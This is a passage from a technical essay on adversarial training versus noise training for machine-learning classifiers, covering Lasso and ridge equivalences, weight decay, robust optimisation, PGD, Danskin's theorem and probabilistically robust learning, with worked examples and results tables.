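Ribeiro and colleagues compare ℓ∞ adversarial training with the Lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error. The standard guarantee for the Lasso needs a λ proportional to the scatter in the targets, which is usually unknown. They prove a similar error bound for adversarial training, with a radius that doesn't depend on the scatter. On a wheat-genetics dataset, a radius chosen this way did about as well as a Lasso tuned by five-fold cross-validation. The 2025 paper extends the closed form to kernel methods, which are linear models on a large, possibly infinite, set of features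 derived from the input. There too, a default radius often did about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

The multiplier has a stranger consequence. It grows without limit as a residual approaches zero, so adversarial training can favour fitting an example exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with a single training example, whose input has length 1 and whose target is 1. The best weights lie along the input, so one number α describes them, with α = 1 a perfect fit and α = 0 no fit at all. The adversarial loss is

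(|1 − α| + ε|α|)².

When ε is below 1, increasing α from 0 to 1 lowers the first part faster than it raises the second, so the minimum is at α = 1. When ε passes 1, the minimum jumps to α = 0. Noise training instead minimises (1 − α)² + σ²α², whose minimum, at α = 1/(1 + σ²), changes smoothly with σ. With ε = σ = 0.5, adversarial training leaves the weight at 1 and noise training shrinks it to 0.8, even though the adversarial penalty is larger at every α between 0 and 1.

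The same thing happens with more data, as long as there are still more weights than examples and the examples are linearly independent. Below a threshold radius, adversarial training returns exactly the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, whereas ridge regression approaches the corresponding ℓ2 solution only as its penalty goes to zero. On synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error fell abruptly to zero at the theoretical threshold. A larger addition to the loss therefore does not guarantee more shrinkage, and in this regime noise with σ = ε can regularise more strongly than adversarial training.

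Random noise is also limited to quadratic penalties in linear regression. Gaussian, uniform and coin-flip noise with the same variance σ² all add σ²‖w‖₂². If the noise is correlated between inputs, with covariance matrix Σ, the penalty becomes wᵀΣw, which is still quadratic. An ℓ∞ adversary introduces ‖w‖₁ into the loss, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, and found that ℓ∞ adversarial training gave almost the same coefficients as the Lasso across a range of strengths.

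With an ℓ2 budget, the coefficients closely resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough ε set them all to zero. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same solution under certain conditions on the data and the size of the weights, and approximately the same solution when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Training a linear model with noise is ridge regression, so well-tuned noise can replace an ℓ2 adversary in those cases.

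Roth and colleagues tried to bring the two methods closer for neural networks. They estimated Σ from the perturbations that attacks such as FGSM and PGD produced, and used it in the squared-gradient penalty. Against perturbations correlated over long distances in the image, this gave over 25% higher accuracy than penalties that ignored the correlations. The penalty takes little compute and has the same form as the noise-training penalty, but it isn't true noise training because its directions come from attacks on the model.

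MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1. An attack of Euclidean length 0.5, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each by less than 0.02, while noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes each by half the range from black to white. A deep network's response to such large noise may have little to do with its slope and curvature at the clean image, so we can't use the trace formula or Bishop's theorem to work out what training on that noise would penalise. This problem doesn't arise in a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere.

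### Logistic regression and weight decay

Classification changes the comparison because the loss levels off for examples that the model gets right with confidence. Give the two classes the labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let m = y(w·x + b) be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). An ℓ∞ adversary lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises

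log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves out a label in deriving this formula. As written, the original formula penalises the weights for one class and rewards them for the other. The version above agrees with a general theorem that Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023.

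L1 weight decay adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss from outside, whatever the margin. In adversarial training ‖w‖₁ sits inside the loss, where its effect depends on the example. For noise, the trace formula gives (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖₂², where p is the predicted probability of either class. Here are the three penalties for 784 weights of equal size, with ε‖w‖₁ = 1, λ = ε and coin-flip noise of ±ε:

| Example | Margin | Clean loss | Adversary adds | Noise adds | L1 decay adds |
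|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.000004 | 1 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.00016 | 1 |
| Confidently wrong | −5 | 5.007 | 0.996 | 0.000004 | 1 |

The adversarial penalty nearly disappears once an example is safely classified, and it applies almost in full to a misclassified one. Noise adds a penalty only where the loss curves, and the logistic loss is nearly straight for examples that are either safely classified or badly misclassified, so the noise penalty is small for both. Badly misclassified examples therefore have little influence on the weights through the noise penalty, even though the adversarial penalty is largest for them.

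Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay is "more 'worst case' than adversarial training" because its penalty remains even when the margin is good. They expected the difference to be larger with several classes, because weight decay treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately, while a single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once. They thought weight decay would overestimate the effect of a perturbation even more in deep networks.

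The experiment trained on MNIST using maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave good results. L1 weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was too strong and left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but had no regularisation benefit.

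Galloway and colleagues found this evidence weak because it consists of one reported error rate with few details of the set-up. They also disputed that the penalty fades in practice, since it fades only for confident correct predictions, which are hard to reach when ε is large. They argue that a newly initialised model fits the data poorly, so for much of its training the loss is nearly linear, as it is for badly misclassified examples. There the adversarial penalty acts much like L1 decay with coefficient ε. When they trained logistic regression on handwritten 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, they saw no automatic fading.

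Their figures show that weight decay should have been tested more thoroughly. Strong L1 decay, with a coefficient of 3.25, lowered the FGSM error to 43%, from 99% for the undefended model of 2014, while the clean error rose from 1.6% to about 4%. L2 decay with the same coefficient lowered the FGSM error to 64%. FGSM training lowered it to about 29%, also with a clean error of about 4%. Adversarial training still did better against the attack it had trained on, but by much less than the 2014 comparison suggests.

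The FGSM-trained model did worse when an attacker could set a few pixels to any value. Changing about 20 well-chosen pixels reduced its accuracy to chance, whereas a model with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. The dual norm offers a plausible explanation. An ℓ∞ adversary penalises ‖w‖₁, which favours a few large weights over many small ones, and an attacker who can change only a few pixels will target the ones with large weights. Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay overall, partly because a large ε can push examples across the boundary and teach the model the wrong class. Their case is strongest for small linear models, which can't bend the boundary around individual examples.

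### When noise has a first-order term

The first-order term drops out of noise training only if the noise averages zero. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, does not average zero. With probability q, it replaces each pixel with black or white at random. For a pixel of brightness x between 0 and 1, the average change is q(½ − x), so bright pixels become darker on average and dark ones brighter.

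Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, worked out the consequences. Gaussian noise gives the curvature penalty (σ²/2) trace(H), the same for every image brightness. Impulse noise adds two terms:

q · Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ)gᵢ + (q/2) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²).

The first term depends on the gradient, and Wiemann and colleagues call it a Jacobian regulariser (a penalty on the model's slopes). It is largest in magnitude for black and white pixels and zero for mid-grey ones. Roth and colleagues had already derived the same kind of term for any noise whose mean isn't zero, though the mean was small enough to ignore for the adversarial perturbations they measured. The second term is again curvature, weighted twice as heavily for a black or white pixel as for a mid-grey one.

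This first-order term is much weaker than the adversary's. It measures the slope of the loss only in the direction that fades the image towards grey, and it can be negative. In the two-variable example, where the gradient is (3, 4), an average shift of (0.1, −0.1) lowers the loss by 0.1 to first order, while the adversary's term is 0.7. Wiemann and colleagues relate their term to the size of the gradient through an upper bound of q times the gradient's length times the image's Euclidean distance from uniform grey. But reducing the term doesn't necessarily reduce this bound. A network could keep the penalty low with a loss that falls as images fade to grey but stays steep in every other direction.

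The expansion may also be less accurate at the noise levels they used, which went as high as q = 0.65. At that level, about two thirds of the pixels carry no information about the original. The formula leaves out the terms between pairs of pixels because they scale with q², but these terms may not be small when q is this large.

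## What does it mean to call adversarial training robust optimisation?

The penalties that each method adds to the loss are approximations for small perturbations, except in linear models. To compare the methods at any size, go back to the two objectives. Noise training minimises the average loss over perturbations drawn from a probability distribution Q, and adversarial training minimises the largest loss over a set S, with no probabilities attached. Under Q, a harmful perturbation counts in proportion to how often it turns up. Under S, it counts in full even if random draws would almost never produce it. (Some objectives lie between the average and the maximum, and virtual adversarial training has the same min-max form with the change in the model's predictions in place of the loss.)

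The basic problem of robust optimisation is to minimise the worst-case loss over a set of disturbances. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, present the field as a methodology for optimisation problems with uncertain data. For example, a farmer who wants the cheapest feed with enough protein may know each ingredient's protein content only to within a few per cent. The range of possible contents is the uncertainty set, and a robust recipe has enough protein for every value in it. In adversarial training, the uncertain data are the training inputs, and each input has its own uncertainty set, usually a ball of radius ε around it.

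Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. They also point out that if the largest loss over S is small, no perturbation in S can fool the model, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. A low average loss under noise does not guarantee this.

### Why minimising the bound can select a different model

If every draw of the noise lies in S, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues remarked. But the gap between the two is small for some models and very large for others, so minimising the worst-case loss can favour a model with a higher average loss.

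In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a data distribution on which this happens. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other features are weak, and each follows a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean that is a small multiple of y. If there are 400 weak features, each with mean 0.2y, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 58% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√400 = 0.05, so its mean is four standard deviations from zero and its sign is wrong for about 0.003% of examples.

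If a coin flip determines whether each feature rises or falls by 0.4, the variance of each weak feature increases from 1 to 1.16. The standard deviation of their average increases only to 0.054, and the error to 0.01%. An adversary instead shifts every weak feature by 0.4 against the label, so their average has mean −0.2y and almost always predicts the wrong label. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 cannot flip its sign.

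The table compares two logistic models, one using only the weak average and the other only the strong feature, each with its weights scaled to minimise the loss under noise:

| Model | Clean error | Error, random ±0.4 | Error, worst shift | Average loss under noise | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak average | 0.003% | 0.01% | 99.997% | 0.0003 | 28 |
| Strong feature | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

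Noise training favours the weak average because its mean loss is several hundred times lower than the strong feature's. Adversarial training favours the strong feature, whose worst-case loss is less than twice its mean loss. For the weak average, the worst-case loss is tens of thousands of times higher than the mean.

A linear model can mix the two kinds of feature, but adversarial training puts no weight on the weak ones. A weak feature with weight wᵢ adds 0.2wᵢ to the margin on average, and the adversary takes away 0.4|wᵢ|, so the margin falls by at least 0.2|wᵢ| on average. The feature also makes the margin vary randomly, which can only raise the average of a convex loss such as the logistic one. Setting the weight of every weak feature to zero therefore lowers the adversarial loss.

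Noise training gives the strong feature some weight, but this doesn't make the model robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on this distribution any classifier with clean error e, linear or not, has at most 19e accuracy under attack. The attack makes an example whose strong feature matches its label look exactly like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature doesn't match. Those clean examples are 19 times rarer, so a classifier can get them wrong and lose little clean accuracy. The best noise-trained linear model has a clean error below 0.1%, so its accuracy under attack is at most 1.9%.

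Increasing the noise would not help either. Coin-flip noise must reach about ±2.2 to lower the weak average's accuracy to 95%, and with noise that large, the sign of the strong feature is right only half the time.

The calculation uses the true distribution, so adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by five percentage points here even with infinitely many examples. That makes it a poor regulariser, if regularising means improving generalisation. On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, and lowered it on full training sets.

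### Alternating between attack and update

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived adversarial training for neural networks from robust optimisation. Their objective is the sum, over training examples, of the largest loss in each example's uncertainty set. An exact method would alternate between finding the worst point in every set with θ fixed and finding the best θ with those points fixed. Both searches are too slow to complete in every round, so Shaham and colleagues take a single step of each. They move each x to the point in its set where a linear approximation of the loss is largest, then take one gradient step in θ using only the perturbed images.

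The shape of the set determines the step. For a gradient of (3, 4) and a radius of 0.1, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are again (0.1, 0.1) and (0.06, 0.08). An ℓ1 set limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the best step puts the whole change on the steepest coordinate, which gives (0, 0.1). On an image, this changes a single pixel, which was sometimes enough to fool their MNIST network. The set need not be a ball. Restricting it to directions in which real data vary gives something close to the manifold tangent classifier, an older method that penalises changes in a network's output along those directions.

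Shaham and colleagues collected perturbed test images that fooled an ordinary network, 1,203 from MNIST and 1,712 from CIFAR-10. They then retrained the network with each kind of set and measured its accuracy:

| Uncertainty set | MNIST, clean | MNIST, perturbed | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
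| ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

The gains on clean images are consistent but small, at most 24 more correct images out of 10,000 on MNIST and 57 on CIFAR-10. Shaham and colleagues didn't train a network on random noise, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing the worst direction. The perturbed images are also an easy test for the retrained networks, because they were the worst case for the original network, not for the retrained ones.

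Shaham and colleagues did attack each retrained network with FGSM perturbations computed for that network, and each resisted the attack better than the original network had. Mądry and colleagues considered this test unreliable too. It gave an accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7, but an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the one-step attack had clearly missed much worse perturbations.

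### A better search for the worst case

Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead, which repeats the step

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they took 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, they took 7 steps of size 2. Each search began at a random point in the set.

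In a deep network, the loss can have many local maxima within S, and PGD may stop at a low one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images. The runs ended far apart, typically in nearly perpendicular directions, but at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but accepted that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist.

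Training against a weak attack can fail completely against a stronger one. In their 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10, a large network trained with FGSM correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images and none of the PGD images. It had learned to keep the loss low at the point in each set that FGSM finds, but the loss stayed high elsewhere. When trained with PGD instead, the same network correctly classified 56.1% of FGSM images and 45.8% of images from a 20-step PGD attack. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

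### Why the gradient at the worst point trains the model

In noise training, the update in θ needs no special justification. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient at one random draw is correct on average. In adversarial training, the quantity to minimise is

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y),

and the worst perturbation, δ*, itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, allows us to ignore that change. If S is closed and bounded, the loss is smooth in θ and δ* is the only maximiser, then

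∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + δ*, y).

Because δ* is at a maximum of the loss, the small shift in δ* when θ changes has no first-order effect on the loss. A training program can therefore treat the perturbed image as a fixed input, without differentiating through the attack.

Consider a model with a single weight w that predicts w times its input. The input and target are both 1, the loss is the squared error, and the adversary can change the input by at most ε = 0.1. At w = 0.5 the worst input is 0.9. Near this weight the robust loss is (1 − 0.9w)², and its slope at w = 0.5 is −0.99, the same slope we get by fixing the input at 0.9.

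At w = 1, however, the inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are equally bad. The slope at 0.9 is −0.18, so gradient descent raises w, which increases the loss at 1.1. The slope at 1.1 is 0.22, so descent lowers w, which increases the loss at 0.9. Either step raises the robust loss, no matter how small the step. In this example, w = 1 is already the best weight. With more parameters, a step along either gradient can raise the robust loss even where improvement is still possible, if the gradients for two tied perturbations have a negative dot product.

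Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any maximiser lowers φ. They showed that φ rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink φ can rise in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and proposed a corrected update. On CIFAR-10, the corrected update increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable. However, Latorre and colleagues report that PGD training performs better on networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

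Ties do less harm in convex problems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) includes a convex version of the theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient (a generalised slope) of φ. Descent along subgradients reaches the minimum if the steps shrink suitably, even though single steps may increase φ. Deep networks are not convex in θ, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

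Two more of the theorem's conditions fail for typical networks. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training almost never reaches one exactly. PGD also returns only an approximate maximiser. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the gradient at a point that isn't optimal can be zero, which stops training even though the robust loss could still fall. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply but finds that training works in practice.

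Mądry and colleagues defend the approximation by shrinking S to a region in which the perturbation PGD found maximises the loss. The theorem then covers an adversary confined to that region. Their best evidence is that, in their experiments, the loss on PGD images fell steadily throughout training. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object to having the model and the attacker compete over the same loss, because algorithms built this way have not produced enough robustness.

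### When worst-case training is ordinary regularisation

Long before adversarial training, researchers knew that some robust optimisation problems are equivalent to regularised problems. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) studied regression in which the inputs and targets are both uncertain within known limits. They showed that minimising the worst-case error is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, with a penalty strength that follows from the size of the uncertainty.

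The version in which only the inputs are uncertain is easy to derive. Put the training inputs in the rows of a matrix X and let an adversary add a matrix Δ whose squared entries sum to at most γ². Then

max over Δ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖y − Xw‖₂ + γ‖w‖₂.

The adversary can lengthen the vector of residuals by at most γ‖w‖₂, which it achieves by shifting each input along w in proportion to that example's residual. If two examples have residuals of 3 and 4, their inputs move by 0.6γ and 0.8γ. The worst-case loss is therefore the original length of the residual vector plus γ‖w‖₂. Except at extreme values of γ, minimising this sum gives the same family of solutions as ridge regression, as does noise training. So for a linear model, optimising for the average perturbation and for the worst one can lead to the same regulariser. Adversarial training regularises differently because each example has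 its own budget, so the adversary moves a well-fitted input as far as a badly fitted one.

Each column of Δ holds the changes to one feature across all examples. If the limit applies to each column separately, the penalty becomes a multiple of ‖w‖₁, as in the Lasso. Shaham and colleagues cite this result as showing that the Lasso's sparse solutions are a consequence of robustness.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a similar equivalence for classification in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. Suppose an adversary can move the training points by a total distance of c, divided among them in any way. If no flat boundary separates the classes, the worst total hinge loss is exactly the clean total plus c‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. Moving a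 point by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖∗, and by exactly that much if the point is misclassified and moves in the worst direction. Every flat boundary misclassifies at least one point in this case, so the adversary can achieve the largest possible increase by moving one such point the full distance c.

If each of n examples has its own budget of c, the total movement can reach nc, which Xu and colleagues consider overly conservative. They mention earlier experiments in which ordinary norm regularisation often did better than per-example robustness when the disturbances were noise-like. Adversarial training uses per-example budgets, so these results are some evidence for milder methods when there is no attacker.

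Xu and colleagues also explain how worst-case training could improve clean accuracy. They treat the test set as a slightly moved copy of the training set, and pair test points with training points of the same label at a distance of at most c. The average hinge loss on the paired test points is then at most the training loss on their partners plus c‖w‖₂. As the sample grows, the share of test points without a partner goes to zero. This gives a reason for robustness to help generalisation. But the proof divides the input space into cubes with diagonal c, which for MNIST with c = 1 means 28⁷⁸⁴ cubes, so it gives no useful estimate of how much robustness helps on images.

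### Uncertainty about the whole distribution

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the set around each input with a set of data distributions. They minimise the largest expected loss over all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the original. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If movement is measured by squared distance, the adversary can move vulnerable examples a long way and leave others alone, as long as the average squared distance stays within the limit.

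In practice, Sinha and colleagues charge the adversary for distance instead of fixing a budget. The loss for an input x becomes

max over δ of [ J(θ, x + δ, y) − γ‖δ‖² ].

If the loss is smooth and the penalty weight γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, and the expression in brackets has a single peak. Gradient ascent finds this peak quickly, and because it is unique, Danskin's theorem applies exactly. Training then provably converges at the same rate as ordinary training on a non-convex loss. The method also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. But it protects only against small to moderate perturbations, and it needs smooth units because finding the worst case in a ReLU network is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently). Training took 5 to 10 times as long as usual.

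Where the loss is nearly linear, with gradient g, the adversary's best move is g/(2γ), and the penalty is ‖g‖₂²/(4γ). For a well-calibrated model, small noise adds a penalty of (σ²/2)‖g‖₂², which is the same when γ = 1/(2σ²). With σ = 0.1, a gradient of length 1 and 784 input dimensions, both penalties are 0.005, but the adversary moves the input by 0.01 while the noise typically moves it by 2.8. This comparison assumes the small-noise approximation still holds over the larger distance.

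## Can random sampling replace the search for the worst case?

A single draw of noise is a weak attack, but a training program could add noise to an image a thousand times, compute the loss on each copy and train on the copy with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training in similar terms, as "hard example mining among the set of noisy inputs". Whether sampling can replace the search depends on how fast the highest loss rises with the number of draws.

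### The worst of many draws

Take the linear classifier with 784 weights of equal size m again. With ε = 0.25, an adversary moves the score by 196m, and one draw of random signs typically moves it by 7m. If we keep only the most harmful of several draws, the average result is:

| Draws | Most harmful draw moves the score by | Share of the adversary's effect | Signs right, out of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
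| 10 | 11m | 5% | 414 |
| 1,000 | 23m | 12% | 437 |
| 1,000,000 | 34m | 17% | 460 |
| Adversary | 196m | 100% | 784 |

Random sampling approaches the worst case slowly because the largest movement it finds grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its average. With d equal weights, it implies that a draw achieves at least a fraction f of the adversary's effect with probability at most exp(−f²d/2). For half the effect and 784 pixels, the bound is exp(−98), or about 3 in 10⁴³. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, it is exp(−384).

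One gradient computation, which takes a forward and a backward pass, gives all 784 signs. A search without gradients can start from random signs, flip one pixel's sign at a time and keep each flip that raises the loss. It finds the full 196m after 785 evaluations of the loss. A million independent draws do much worse because no draw builds on the ones before it.

### Objectives between the average and the maximum

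Deep networks are not linear, so the calculation might be too pessimistic for them. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, provide measurements, although their main aim was different. They wanted an objective that could slide from noise training to adversarial training, and proposed

( E[ J(θ, x + δ, y)^q ] )^(1/q),

where the average E runs over random perturbations δ. At q = 1 this is the average loss under noise. As q grows, the largest losses dominate, and in the limit only the maximum counts.

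Suppose 1% of perturbations give a loss of 10 and the rest a loss of 0.1. The objective is 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100. If the harmful share p is much smaller, those perturbations contribute about 10 × p^(1/q), so they matter only when q is at least comparable to ln(1/p). With a share of exp(−98) and q = 98, they would contribute 3.7. In principle, an objective with q of about 100 can therefore account for perturbations that random draws would never produce.

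Random draws give a poor estimate of the objective because they again miss the perturbations that dominate it. With q = 1,000 and 500 draws, the estimate is within 1% of the largest loss among the draws, so the results of Rice and colleagues at that setting effectively measure the loss on the worst of 500 noisy copies. Real networks fit the pessimistic calculation well. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the average loss under noise was 0.45, the worst of 500 draws gave about 1.22, and PGD reached 18.1. On MNIST, the worst of 2,000 draws gave about 0.27, against 11.6 for PGD.

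To get better estimates, Rice and colleagues sample from a distribution that changes as the sampling proceeds. The distribution starts as plain noise, then weights each perturbation by its loss raised to a power t, which increases from 0 to q. The geometric mean of the losses along the way estimates the objective. They draw the samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the perturbation like a particle. The gradient of the log loss accelerates it more strongly as t increases, random kicks keep it exploring, and it bounces off the limits at ±ε. At q = 1,000, this method raised the CIFAR-10 estimate from 1.22 to 4.99, and much of the increase came from using the gradient.

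In the same estimates on CIFAR-10, at q = 10 the noise-trained network had a lower loss than the network adversarially trained with PGD (0.55 against 0.73), but at q = 100 it had a higher loss (1.49 against 0.74). The PGD-trained network's loss barely changed from q = 10 to q = 100.

Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on these objectives, which amounts to a direct test of training on the worst draw. With q = 1,000 and 50 draws per image, nearly all the weight in each update falls on the most harmful draw. The guided sampler took the same number of steps, 50 per image. Here are the losses of the trained networks:

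| Training on MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Average loss under noise | Loss under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.043 | 11.6 |
| Average of 50 draws (noise training) | 0.032 | 7.4 |
| Worst of 50 draws | 0.025 | 3.5 |
| Guided sampling, q = 1,000 | 0.024 | 1.6 |
| PGD | 0.039 | 0.27 |

Training on the worst random draw instead of averaging over draws halves the loss under attack and also lowers the average loss under noise. But the loss under attack is still about 13 times that of the PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found this kind of training difficult because a reasonable estimate needs too many samples.

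Sampling works much better when the perturbation has only a few degrees of freedom. Rice and colleagues also flipped, rotated, rescaled and cropped images, and describing these changes takes about five numbers per image instead of 3,072. The worst of 500 random transformations gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 network a loss of about 3.9. A longer search found a loss of 5.6, which is a lower limit because the search may have missed worse combinations. After the network was trained on random transformations, the longer search found a loss of 2.0. For small rotations and shifts, random sampling is a workable substitute for an attack.

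### Training on the worst share of the noise

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that a few rare perturbations cause most of the drawbacks of adversarial training, so training should be allowed to ignore them. They choose a tolerated share ρ of noise draws, such as 1%, and minimise the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most that share of draws. This value is essentially the maximum loss when ρ = 0 and the median loss when ρ = ½, and the median equals the mean when the losses are spread symmetrically.

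This quantity is hard to optimise directly, so they replace it with an upper bound from finance, the conditional value at risk. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the draws, or

min over α of α + (1/ρ) · E[ max(0, J(θ, x + δ, y) − α) ].

At each update, the program draws a set of noisy copies, adjusts the threshold α until roughly a fraction ρ of them have a loss above it, and updates the model using only the copies above the threshold. The method never computes a gradient with respect to the input.

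For the 784-weight classifier with random signs, the worst 1% of draws move the score by about 19m on average, so the method trains against roughly a tenth of the adversary's effect. The theory in the paper has the same scaling. For two bell-curve classes and noise from an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, the best linear classifier under this objective is the one that would be best against a true adversary with a budget of approximately

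ε · z / √d,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 1%, z is 2.33, and with 3,072 inputs the effective budget is 4% of ε. Robey and colleagues present this as good news, since the cost in clean accuracy vanishes in high dimensions for any ρ above zero. The protection against a real adversary vanishes with it.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ budget 8/255) bear this out. The last column gives the share of test images that keep the correct label in at least 99% of noise draws:

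| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct in 99% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Worst share of the noise | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| q-norm objective, guided sampling | 85.07% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

Noise training gained nothing here on either measure. Concentrating training on the worst share of the same noise improved reliability under noise by more than nine points with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so it is the better choice for someone who expects random disturbances. This method gave no useful protection against PGD on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it reached 26% accuracy under attack, compared with 5% for noise training and 94% for PGD training.

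The same experiments include a sampling method that does resist attack. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) draws perturbations from a distribution weighted by the loss, using gradient steps with added noise, and argues that training doesn't need the exact worst case. This method reached 50.02% accuracy under PGD, slightly above PGD training. Random sampling can therefore be part of a strong defence, but using gradients in the sampler doesn't guarantee one. The guided sampling in the table also uses gradients and reached only 3.24%.

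### Does adversarial training win at this game too?

Later work questioned whether these intermediate objectives are worth having. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods on seven datasets, using 229 trained models. They measured accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random perturbations. Adversarial training usually beat the methods designed for probabilistic robustness on both measures, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

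This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, where the specialised method led by about six points. Part of the difference may come from how much mistakes on clean images affect each measure. The PGD-trained network lost only two points between clean accuracy and the 99% test, while the network trained on the worst share of the noise lost five and the noise-trained network lost 15. Adversarial training makes a network's answers very stable under noise, but more of them are wrong even without noise.

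Some papers also study the mathematics of the objective itself. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) modifies the objective for two-class problems and studies when an optimal classifier exists.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) is the newest proposal, and it is close to noise training. It generates adversarial examples by noisy gradient steps, which in the long run draw each perturbation in proportion to its Gaussian probability times exp(cJ), where J is the loss and c is a constant. It then weights each example in proportion to exp(−cJ), which cancels the exp(cJ) factor and makes extreme examples count less. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that this objective is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, up to constants.

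But the two exponentials cancel, so averaging with these weights gives the plain Gaussian average, and the exact objective is the average loss under Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the exact gradient as the number of samples grows. By this calculation, that is the gradient of noise training. In practice, each update uses a limited number of samples, all from the attack, and the weights only change how much each one counts. This keeps the method close to adversarial training. The paper reports consistent gains in probabilistic robustness, and its weights also improved PGD training by that measure. If the calculation is right, those gains depend on using too few samples for the convergence result to apply.

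### Noise with a shape

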